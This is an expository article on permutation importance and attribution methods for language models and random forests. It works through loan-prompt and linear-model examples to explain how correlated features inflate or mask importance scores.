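# Permutation importance and gradient attribution for language models, and how correlated inputs mislead both

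## What it means for an input to drive a language model's output

Permutation importance and attribution are two ways to find out which parts of an input a machine-learning model depends on. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 together with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input across many examples and measures how much worse a trained model then predicts. Attribution scores each part of a single example by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers developed many of these methods for tables and images and now apply them to language models. Both approaches can mislead when several inputs carry the same information, and text is an extreme case of this.

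### From tokens to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post on the *Mindful Modeler* newsletter, the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. Given these tokens, the model returns one probability for each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5). To produce a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A language model can therefore be seen as a classifier with many classes, and methods built for classifiers can in principle be applied to it.

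Most of these methods use the logarithm of the probability. In the Krusty Krab example the likeliest next token is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, or 36%. A certainty has log-probability zero, and the value falls without limit as the token becomes less likely. Log-probabilities also add where probabilities multiply, so the log-probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to an input x is a sum over its tokens:

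log P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses exactly this sum as the quantity to divide among the input tokens.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. For language models, it is usually the negative log-probability of the correct token. If the correct token had a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if it had a probability of 0.15, the loss is 1.90. Unlike a log-probability, a loss requires a correct answer to compare with.

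A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The gradient of an output is a list of slopes, one for each input number, giving the rate at which the output changes when that number changes very slightly. Gradient methods for text work on the embeddings because a word such as "student" can't be changed very slightly.

### What counts as a feature

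Suppose a bank sends a language model prompts of the following kind (the applicant is invented):

> Income: 3,600 a year. Job: student. Note: Applicant is 16 and still at school. Works Saturdays in a bakery for about 300 a month. Wants to buy a laptop; mother will co-sign. Decision (approve or refuse):

The bank can get a decision from the model by comparing the probabilities of "approve" and "refuse" as the next token. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same method for deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative.

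A feature is any part of the input that an analyst scores as one unit. In the loan prompt it could be the token "16", the word "bakery", the passage "mother will co-sign", or the whole job field. The choice sets the level of detail and also affects what the prompt says once a feature is removed. Removing only the token "300" leaves "for about a month", which changes the meaning of the sentence, while removing the whole sentence leaves a note that a loan officer might well have written. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* similarly groups the three tokens of the place name "Palm Coast", so that an analyst can switch them on and off together. However, a score for a group does not show which of its members mattered.

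Language models add a further complication because their own words become inputs. Suppose the bank asks for a reason before the decision, and the model writes that the applicant is a minor and then "refuse". The token "refuse" depends partly on "minor", a word the bank never supplied. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how large this share can be by running a small open model on 120 factual questions and scoring the inputs with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total score, the question 25%, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Someone who took these figures to describe the prompt would conclude that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the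 generated words fixed and scored the prompt alone, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. On average, only 56% of the top five stayed in the top five.

The scale used to measure the output also affects how prompt tokens rank. Nguyen scored the same generated tokens by probability, log-probability, and logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The resulting rankings of prompt tokens had rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. The experiment covers one method, mainly one model, and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the question "what drove the output?" is incomplete without specifying which output, on what scale, and which parts of the input are candidates.

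### This output, this model, or the data

Once those choices are settled, a person might still want to know three things about the job field. The local question is whether the decision about this applicant depended on it. The global question is whether the model relies on it across thousands of applications. The data question is whether an applicant's job helps predict repayment at all, whichever model is used.

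Local and global answers can differ. Suppose one note in a thousand mentions a recent bankruptcy. That sentence may determine the model's output for those few applicants, yet it will have little effect on an average over all applications. Conversely, income may matter a great deal on average but hardly at all for an applicant whose mother has agreed to co-sign. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reserve the word "attribution" for the local task of dividing one prediction among its features, which is the best way to use it.

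People confuse the global question with the data question more often, perhaps because both have answers of the form "job is important". Reliance is how far a trained model's output or accuracy depends on a feature, while informativeness is a property of the world that produced the data. A model can ignore an informative feature or rely on an uninformative one, such as an applicant's first name. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this confusion with a well-known bicycle rental dataset of 731 observations and 12 features. An imagined data scientist trains a random forest and ranks the features twice, once by permutation importance and once by retraining the model without each feature. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records rank near the top both times, but in a different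 order. Both rankings can be correct, because permutation importance shuffles a feature without changing the trained model, while retraining lets a new model compensate with the other features.

The data question also has two versions: whether a feature is informative about the outcome alone, and whether it is informative given everything else. Ewald and colleagues separate them with two small examples. In the first, the outcome is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match. Either coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but the two together determine it. In the second, the outcome equals one feature, and another feature is a slightly noisy copy of that one. The copy predicts the outcome well by itself but adds nothing once the original is known. Because the two versions can have different answers, no single importance score can measure both.

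Attribution identifies which parts of the input the model used, but not how the model processed them, as the Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes explain. Mechanistic interpretability studies that processing by examining the network's internal components.

### Two families of methods

Permutation importance belongs to a family of global methods, which change a feature across a whole dataset and measure the rise in loss. These methods need many examples with known correct answers, but no access to the model's internals. The other family is local and scores the parts of a single input, either by computing gradients, which requires access to the network, or by removing parts and running the model again, which does not. Local methods need no correct answer because their scores concern the output the model gave, whether or not it was right.

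The families overlap. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods, including permutation tests and the popular attribution method SHAP, as variations on simulating a feature's absence and recording what changes. Averaging local scores over many inputs also gives a global ranking. Unlike permutation importance, however, this average doesn't use the true answers, as Ewald and colleagues point out for SHAP. A feature that changes a model's outputs without making them more accurate can therefore rank high on averaged attributions but score near zero on permutation importance.

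### Correlation, dependence and redundancy

Two features are statistically dependent when knowing one changes the probabilities of the other. Correlation, in its usual sense, is narrower. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If income rises until middle age and falls after retirement, its correlation with age may be close to zero even though age is a good guide to income. Features are redundant when they carry the same information, so that any one of them can replace the others. In the loan prompt, "300 a month" repeats the income field and "still at school" repeats the job field. A model given both versions of a fact could use either one or a mixture, and its decisions on ordinary applications might look the same in every case.

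Text is full of correlated inputs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a passage one letter at a time and published the results in 1951. In the sample that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the player had to be told the R, O and O of "ROOM" but then supplied the M, and needed only the V of "VERY" to complete the word. The dependence also reaches much further than the next letter. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) replaced the human guessers with language models and found that in many texts prediction keeps improving as the context grows to at least about 10,000 characters. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one symbol disappear when another is known. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), in natural languages it falls from about 2 bits between neighbouring symbols to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at a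 distance of 512 positions.

These figures are averages over running text. They show dependence, but they don't show that any two passages are interchangeable for a particular decision. Full redundancy comes mostly from repetition. A news item will refer to the same executive by name, job title, pronoun and age within one sentence, and a loan file states the applicant's income on the form and again in the note. In prompts built from a template, the fields also depend on each other. This dependence comes from the population of applicants and has little to do with English. For example, students tend to be younger than retired people.

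### Replacing a feature

To test the job field without leaving it blank, an analyst has to replace its value. Marginal replacement draws the new value from P(job), ignoring the other features. Shuffling does this by giving each application the job of another, randomly chosen applicant. Conditional replacement draws from P(job | income, note), so the new job is plausible given the rest of the application.

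Marginal replacement will sometimes put "retired" in the job field of the sixteen-year-old's application, while the note still has her at school and working Saturdays in a bakery. Hooker and Mentch (2019) give a similar medical example in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, where shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record gender produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The model has to extrapolate on such combinations because its training data contained few or no cases like them, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real applicants.

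Conditional replacement avoids the retired child by choosing a job that fits the rest of the prompt. Because the note mentions school, it would nearly always put back the original word, "student", and perhaps now and then choose "apprentice". The prompt then hardly changes, and neither does the output, even if the model relies heavily on the job field. Conditional replacement therefore measures what the job field contributes beyond the information already in the rest of the prompt. In the Shapley setting, a feature's score is its average contribution over all orders in which features could be added. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of filling in absent features agree in this setting only when the features are independent of one another, and in text they are not.

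Researchers disagree about which replacement is right. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for marginal replacement. It treats attribution as a causal question about what the model would output if somebody set the input to another value, which makes correlations among applicants irrelevant. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and deliberately left out body mass index. Shapley values with marginal replacement gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional replacement gave it a positive share of the credit because it is correlated with features that the model did use.

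Conditional Shapley values are useless to a rejected borrower, and Chen and colleagues tested this point on real loan records. They took a model that predicts default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and conditional Shapley values, and set the top-ranked features to their average one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking. The test favors that ranking, however, because it changes features without adjusting the others, just as marginal replacement does. The conditional ranking did better in a simulation of scientific discovery, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response. It recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had dropped.

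Marginal replacement is easier to justify for a linear model than for a language model. A linear model gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are, so an impossible combination, such as a retired schoolgirl, doesn't make the measurement any less reliable. A language model may treat "retired" differently in a schoolgirl's application than in a pensioner's.

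## How permutation importance works

Permutation importance applies marginal replacement to a whole dataset at once. This takes very little work in random forests, because each tree already has a set of examples that were left out of its training.

### Random forests and out-of-bag examples

A decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no tests. A tree for loans might first split applicants by whether they earn more than 2,000 a month, then split the lower earners by whether they have a co-signer. For each final group, it predicts the most common outcome among the training examples in that group. Single trees are easy to read but unstable, since a slightly different training set can produce a very different tree.

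A random forest reduces this instability by combining many trees. In the version Breiman describes in *Random Forests* (2001), the algorithm trains each tree on its own bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the original data but drawn from it with replacement, so some examples appear two or three times and others not at all. At each split, the algorithm chooses from only a small random selection of the features, which makes the trees less alike. The forest predicts by majority vote, or by averaging the trees' predictions if the outcome is a number.

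With n examples, a single draw misses a particular example with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for large n. Each tree therefore never sees roughly a third of the data, called its out-of-bag examples, and each example is out-of-bag for roughly a third of the trees. The out-of-bag loss is the error when only those trees vote on each example, and it gives a fair estimate of how the forest will do on new data. Breiman cites his own earlier experiments, in which this estimate was as accurate as one from a separate test set as large as the training set.

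### Breiman's procedure

After growing each tree, Breiman's program shuffles one column among the tree's out-of-bag examples. The column keeps the same values, but they now belong to the wrong examples. The program runs the altered examples down the tree, saves the tree's votes, and does the same for every other column. Once the forest is complete, it counts each example's out-of-bag votes with a given column shuffled and compares the winning class with the true one. The column's importance is the percentage by which the resulting error rate exceeds the ordinary out-of-bag error rate.

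Breiman tried permutation importance on a random forest that predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error. A forest trained on that issue alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as one trained on all 16.

Later software usually measures importance tree by tree. According to the manual page *Extract variable importance measure*, R's randomForest package records each tree's out-of-bag error before and after shuffling, averages the differences over all trees, and by default scales the average by dividing it by the standard deviation of the differences. Measuring each tree separately can detect effects that Breiman's original version misses, because shuffling can change a few trees' votes without changing the majority. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable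 importance measures*, advise against interpreting the size of the scaled score, because it depends on how many trees the forest has.

### The general formula on six rows

Shuffling doesn't require trees. For any trained model f and loss L, Hooker and Mentch write the importance of feature j as a sum over examples:

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Suppose a lender wants to predict how many of 12 monthly payments a borrower will make on time. It has records of six borrowers (all numbers here are invented) and fits a linear model to them:

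predicted payments = 2 + 2 × income + 2 × co-signer

Income is in thousands per month, and co-signer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The last three columns show one random shuffle of income.

| Borrower | Income | Co-signer | Payments made | Predicted | Squared error | Shuffled income | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
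| C | 3 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Total | | | | | 4 | | | 52 |

The score for income is 52 − 4 = 48, or 8 per borrower. Half of it comes from borrower F, whose income dropped from 3 to 1. If the lender instead shuffles the co-signer column so that only A, C and E have a co-signer, the total rises from 4 to 20, so the co-signer score is 16.

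The score depends on the shuffle. If A traded incomes with D, B with E, and C with F, the column would stay the same and income would score zero. For a linear model fitted by least squares and scored on the same data, Hooker and Mentch prove that the average score over all possible shuffles is 2β² Σ(x − x̄)², where β is the feature's coefficient and x̄ is the feature's mean. This gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 for income and 2 × 4 × 1.5 = 12 for the co-signer.

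The two features have the same coefficient, so their scores differ only because one varies more than the other among these six people. A permutation score therefore depends on both the model and the people it is evaluated on. If the lender evaluated the same model on borrowers who all earned 2,000 a month, income would score zero.

The table is also unusual in that every income occurs both with and without a co-signer, so the model never has to extrapolate when a column is shuffled.

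### Model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, treat the score as an estimate of a property of the model called model reliance. To define it for income, they draw two people at random from the population and combine the income of one with the outcome and all other features of the other. The model's expected loss on such mixtures is e_switch, its expected loss on real people is e_orig, and model reliance is the ratio e_switch / e_orig. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature becomes uninformative, and a value of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. Values below 1 are possible if, for example, the model treats a feature as a good sign when it is a bad one, so that scrambling it lowers the loss.

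Reliance can also be defined as the difference e_switch − e_orig, as in the loan table. The ratio has no units, but it becomes very large when the original loss is close to zero. Fisher and colleagues' error bounds for the ratio therefore assume that the original loss stays above some positive minimum, which isn't necessary for the difference.

The estimate of e_switch is the average loss over every pairing of one person's feature value with another person's remaining data. The loan table has 6 × 5 = 30 such pairings. For income, the average loss is 7.07 over these pairings and 0.67 on the real rows, a ratio of 10.6 and a difference of 6.4. For the co-signer, the ratio is 4.6 and the difference is 2.4.

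The difference of 6.4 is higher than the average of 32/6 = 5.33 per borrower from ordinary shuffles, because an ordinary shuffle leaves, on average, one borrower with their own value. This multiplies the expected score by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of borrowers, so it hardly matters on a large dataset. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) proves that, in general, the expected score over random shuffles, suitably rescaled, equals the difference form of model reliance.

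Averages over all pairs are U-statistics, a class that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. Fisher and colleagues can therefore show that their estimate of e_switch is unbiased and approximately normally distributed in large samples, and that the probability of a large error has a known upper limit. However, 10,000 rows require almost 100 million predictions per feature. Another estimator splits the data in half and swaps the feature between the halves, so each row needs only one new prediction. It is also unbiased for randomly ordered data, but much noisier on small samples. In the loan table, A to C have the same incomes in the same order as D to F, so its estimate of the model's reliance on income would be exactly 1.

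Fisher and colleagues applied the measure to COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Because they had no access to the system, they trained a stand-in model to predict its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and evaluated it on 2,873 defendants not used in training. Shuffling race and sex together raised the stand-in's squared error by 9% (a reliance of 1.09). Shuffling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony raised it by 178% (2.78). These figures apply only to the stand-in, because COMPAS could produce similar scores in another way. To address this problem, they spend most of the paper examining how widely reliance can vary among models that predict about equally well.

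### Choices that change the score

**Training or held-out data.** An overfitted model may rely on a chance pattern in an irrelevant column of its training data. Shuffling that column in the training data then raises the loss, so the column appears important. On new data the pattern is absent, so the score is close to zero. *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator for Black Box Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrates this by simulating 100 examples whose outcome depends on two features, then adding more and more irrelevant features. Scores computed from the training error were biased, especially for the irrelevant features.

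Held-out data are the better default for finding out what helps the model predict. Training data can still help diagnose overfitting. According to *Permutation feature importance*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, a feature that matters on the training set but not on held-out data may be causing the model to overfit. Fisher and colleagues prove that reusing the training data is acceptable if the class of possible models is simple enough for the sample size. That condition is hard to meet for a large neural network.

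Repeating the shuffle and averaging the results reduces the effect of chance. An example in the scikit-learn manual uses 30 shuffles per feature for a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. A blood measurement called s5 has a mean importance of 0.204 and body mass index has 0.176, with standard deviations of about 0.05 across the shuffles, so a single shuffle could easily have reversed their order.

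More shuffles can't make up for too few rows, though. According to *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023), having few evaluation examples adds more variance to the score than having few shuffles. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) gives a simple 95% confidence interval that reflects the spread over rows: the mean rise in loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the income shuffle in the loan table, this is 8 ± 6.1. Six rows are too few for the approximation to be reliable (it works well from about 100), but the wide interval shows how uncertain the score is with so few rows.

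Such an interval applies to one trained model. A lender who retrains every month may care more about how strongly models trained this way tend to rely on income. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) call this learner importance in *xplainfi*. Measuring it usually means retraining on many resampled versions of the data. Because these versions overlap, the scores are not independent, and an ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow. Their R package offers a corrected interval and warns users who use it with fewer than 10 resamplings.

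A feature's importance score depends on the loss used to measure error. In the loan table, borrower F accounts for half of income's score under squared error but only a third under absolute error, because squaring gives large mistakes more weight. In the scikit-learn manual's diabetes example, the features rank in the same order under three different measures, but the patient's sex passes the manual's cutoff for a clear effect under only two of them.

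The choice of metric can matter much more for a classifier. Suppose that shuffling the job field lowers the probability of the correct answer, "approve", from 0.95 to 0.55. The decision is still "approve", so accuracy doesn't change and the field gets an importance of zero on this example. But the negative log-probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60. An analyst who measures only accuracy will miss any effect that doesn't change a decision.

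An analyst can also measure how far shuffling an input moves the model's output, which, like averaging attributions, requires no true answers. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier work by Datta and others that does this. Borrower C's prediction falls from 8 to 6 when her income is shuffled, but she made 7 payments, so the error is 1 either way. She adds nothing to a score based on loss, although her prediction depends on her income. A score based on output would count the change.

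### Split-based importance

Random forests have another importance measure, which needs no shuffling and is available as soon as training ends. A tree-growing algorithm chooses each split to make the resulting groups purer, and a common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in the group. A group of five borrowers who repaid and five who defaulted has an impurity of 0.5. If a split on income puts four who repaid and one who defaulted in one group, and the reverse in the other, each group has an impurity of 0.32, so the algorithm credits income with a decrease of 0.18. It weights each decrease by the share of the data that reaches the split, adds up the decreases for each feature, and averages over trees. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, note that this measure is the default for almost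 every tree-based model in Python.

Its weakness is that features with many values have more chances to look useful. Strobl and colleagues explain that a feature with two categories can split the data in only one way, while one with four unordered categories can split it in seven. With 20 categories, there are 524,287 ways. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, and with that many to choose from, some will look good by luck.

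Zhou and Hooker generated 1,000 examples with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, none related to the outcome, and repeated the experiment 100 times. All five features received positive scores, and categorical features with more categories scored higher. When they made the outcome depend on the two-category feature, it ranked first in the regression version only when its coefficient exceeded 0.6, with noise that had a standard deviation of 1. Their correction also uses data that the tree did not see when choosing its splits, so a useless feature has an expected score of zero. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents another correction that is almost as fast to compute as the original measure.

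According to the scikit-learn manual, permutation importance does not have this bias. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, this was true of the average score, which was close to zero for useless features. But scores for useless features with many categories varied more from run to run, which made them less reliable. Each run had 120 examples and five features, of which only one, with two categories, was informative. When the probability of the outcome was 70% in one category and 30% in the other, a standard random forest's unscaled permutation score ranked this feature first in 93% of runs. When the probabilities were 55% and 45%, it did so in only 19%, no better than chance. A different kind of forest, with unbiased splits and samples drawn without replacement, raised these rates to 99% and 37%.

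### What the score leaves out

A permutation score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) therefore recommends combining it with other tools, such as partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature takes each of its values in turn. In the loan table, the average prediction rises from 5 payments at an income of 1 to 7 at 2 and 9 at 3. If the data were reversed so that richer borrowers paid less reliably, the plot would slope downward, but income's average permutation score would still be 32.

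The score also counts interactions between features more than once. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, explains that shuffling a feature also destroys all its interactions, so each feature involved receives the full value of the interaction. With the two coins that determine an outcome only in combination, shuffling either one lowers a perfect model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Their scores therefore add up to 100 percentage points, although accuracy would fall by only 50 points if the model had no information.

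The score also does not explain a single output, because it averages over examples. Random forests allow a version for individual cases. Lecture slides published by CUSO, a group of universities in western Switzerland, describe a method that takes all the trees for which one case is out-of-bag and compares their error rate on that case before and after shuffling. In the slides' illustration, 10% of these trees misclassify the case before the shuffle and 35% after. This method requires hundreds of separately trained trees that can disagree about the case, which a single language model does not have.

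Finally, a score applies only to the model it was computed on. The scikit-learn manual warns that a feature with low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one, and advises checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its scores. A feature with a high score may also add little to a model that already uses another feature. Breiman applied his method to a different diabetes dataset with 768 patients and eight features. The second feature scored highest by far, followed by the eighth and the sixth. He then trained a new forest on the second feature alone, and its error was 29.7%. Adding the sixth reduced the error to 26.4%, but adding the higher-ranked eighth instead reduced it only to 29.4%, because the eighth carries some of the same information as the second.

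## Why correlated features distort permutation importance

Correlation between features, as in Breiman's diabetes data, distorts permutation scores in two opposite ways. Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that were absent from the training data, and the model's errors on them can make the feature look too important. But when a model divides its reliance among several nearly identical features, shuffling only one of them reduces accuracy very little, so all of them can look unimportant. The two effects are easier to separate in a model small enough to work out by hand.

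### Two correlated features in a linear model

Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂ + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ², and that a model has learned this relationship exactly, so f = x₁ + x₂. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. On unpermuted rows, the model's only error is ε, so its expected squared error is σ².

Shuffling x₁ replaces it with x₁′, the value from some other row. The error becomes:

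y − (x₁′ + x₂) = x₁ − x₁′ + ε

The x₂ terms cancel. Since x₁ and x₁′ are independent and each has variance 1, the expected square of their difference is 2. The expected loss is therefore 2 + σ², and subtracting the original σ² leaves a permutation importance of 2. The same steps give x₂ an importance of 2. The correlation doesn't appear in this calculation, so both scores are 2 whether it is 0 or 0.99.

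If we shuffle the pair together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row, the error is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁′ + x₂′) + ε. The variance of x₁ + x₂ is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so the joint importance is 2 × 3.8 = 7.6. (Shuffling the two columns separately would give 5.8, because the replacement values would no longer be correlated with each other.) With uncorrelated features, the joint importance would be 4, the sum of the two single scores. Here the single scores add up to only about half the joint importance.

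Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) point out in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* that no single-feature score reveals this joint value. Their formula for it leaves out the factor of 2 and would give 3.8 here.

### How near-copies hide one another

The gap between individual and joint importance widens as the number of copies grows. Suppose the outcome depends on a single quantity with variance 1. If the data contain that quantity in one column and the model gives it a weight of 2, the column scores 2 × 2² = 8. If the data contain k identical copies and the model divides the weight evenly, each copy has a weight of 2/k and scores 8/k². Two copies score 2 each, and ten copies score 0.08 each, although the joint importance is 8 in every case. An analyst who discarded every feature scoring below 0.1 would discard all ten copies, which contain all the information the model uses to predict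 the outcome.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out the theory behind this effect. They consider additive models, in which the prediction is a sum of separate functions fⱼ, one for each feature. If the model matches the true relationship, a feature's permutation importance is 2 Var[fⱼ(Xⱼ)], or twice the variance of its own contribution. They then take two features with variance 1 that have the same covariance τ with the outcome and a correlation of c with each other. The best linear model gives each a weight of τ/(1 + c), so each one scores:

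2 (τ / (1 + c))²

With τ = 0.7, the score falls from 0.98 for uncorrelated features to 0.27 at a correlation of 0.9. For p features that are all correlated with one another, the denominator becomes 1 − c + pc. At c = 0.5, each feature scores 0.44 when there are two, 0.03 when there are ten, and 0.001 when there are 62. In simulations with forests of 1,000 trees, the measured scores fell along the same curves.

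Negative correlation instead inflates the scores. If two features both raise the outcome but tend to move in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel in the data, so the model needs large weights on both. With τ = 0.2 and c = −0.9, each feature scores 8, compared with 0.08 if they were uncorrelated.

Masking can also reverse a ranking. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated a pair of features with τ = 0.7 and a mutual correlation of 0.9, four independent features with τ = 0.6, and some irrelevant ones. The formula gives each member of the pair a score of 0.27 and each of the four weaker features a score of 0.72, and the forest did rank the pair below them. After one member of the pair was removed, the other rose to the top of the ranking. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the scores after every removal. In another simulation, with 100 examples and 200 features,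 six of them relevant, they cut the model down to two features. The average validation error was 0.042 when they recomputed the scores and 0.23 when they used the initial ranking throughout.

Real data can show the same pattern. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites the statistician Bradley Efron's analysis of gene activity in prostate cancer, and suggests that scores there were low because different combinations of genes could yield the prediction. Such scores accurately measure how much the model relies on one column, but not how informative that column is.

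### Predictions where there are no data

In the linear example, real rows lie close to the diagonal x₁ = x₂, because the difference x₁ − x₂ has a variance of only 0.2. Shuffling either feature raises that variance to 2. If the features are normally distributed, about a third of the shuffled rows lie further from the diagonal than 99.7% of the real ones.

Some shuffled rows are impossible. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from gamma-ray astronomy, where each recorded image has a size, a width, a length and a density, which is the logarithm of size / (width × length). Shuffling only the width produces rows in which the density no longer matches the other three values.

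If the true relationship is linear, the slopes that a linear model learns along the diagonal are also right in the empty corners. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) describes extrapolation as straightforward in parametric models, which have a fixed form with a limited set of unknown numbers, and challenging in nonparametric models, where the data determine the form.

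This protection depends on the model having the right form and enough data. A correlation of 0.9 gives each estimated slope about five times the variance it would have with uncorrelated features. A small sample might yield slopes of 1.3 and 0.7 instead of 1 and 1. The model would predict real rows almost as well as before, but its two permutation scores would be 3.4 and 1.0.

Forests and neural networks lack this protection. To measure the damage, Hooker and colleagues simulated data from a formula with known coefficients:

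y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. All features were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. Each of 50 simulations with 2,000 observations trained a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and a linear model, then ranked the features by permutation importance. The correct ranking follows the coefficients, with x₁ to x₅ tied below x₉ and x₁₀.

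When x₁ and x₂ were independent, all three kinds of model recovered this order. When their correlation was 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

Hooker and colleagues then lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should rank below x₃, x₄ and x₅, and varied the correlation and the sample size. In small samples, any correlation pushed the pair above the other three. If rank 1 is the least important feature, the pair's correct average rank is 4, because they tie with x₈ for ranks 3 to 5. More data removed the effect of weak correlation, but under strong correlation the pair's average rank fell toward 4 as the sample grew and never dropped below 5.

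### Why forests and neural networks go wrong differently

Hooker and colleagues ran a smaller simulation in which the outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation parameter of 0.9 with x₁. They trained a forest on 200 such points and repeated this 100 times. A correct model would ignore x₂. The forests roughly did so near the data, but in the empty corners their predictions depended on both features, and x₂ gained importance.

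The cause is the way trees divide up the data. Each final group, or leaf, is a rectangle, and its prediction is the average outcome of the training points inside it. Suppose shuffling produces a row with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1. Almost no training points lie near that corner, so the leaf that contains it extends to the diagonal, where the training points are. In some trees it extends upward to points near (0.9, 0.9) and predicts about 0.9, which is right. In others it extends sideways to points near (0.1, 0.1) and predicts about 0.1. If the trees are evenly split between the two, the forest predicts 0.5. Shuffling x₂ has therefore changed the prediction although x₂ has no effect on the outcome. All forests trained on such data make this error in the same direction, so it is a bias that adding trees doesn't remove.

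Stretched leaves don't fully explain the ten-feature results, where x₁ and x₂ matter equally. If we count only those two terms, the true value at (0.9, 0.1) is 1.0. Trees whose leaves stretch upward predict about 1.8 there, and trees whose leaves stretch sideways predict about 0.2, so their average is correct. Hooker and colleagues also point out that the outcome changes steeply along the diagonal because the two features rise together, so the trees use more of their splits on one or the other.

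The cancellation also fails when software scores each tree separately, as R's randomForest package does. Suppose the original row was (0.9, 0.9), with an outcome of 1.8. After the shuffle, a correct model predicts 1.0 and has a squared error of 0.64. The two kinds of tree have squared errors of 0 and 2.56, which average 1.28. This may be one reason the small-sample inflation was particularly strong for out-of-bag scores.

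A neural network fits a smooth surface, and correlated training data constrain that surface only along the diagonal. Elsewhere, the network's predictions depend on chance differences in training. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the data with the irrelevant x₂, predictions varied much more in the corners than near the data. They suspect a cause similar to the one that makes high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the range of their data. Expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, so this variation inflates permutation scores even if the networks are right on average. Retraining a network should expose the problem because the scores will change, but a retrained forest is likely to make the same mistake again.

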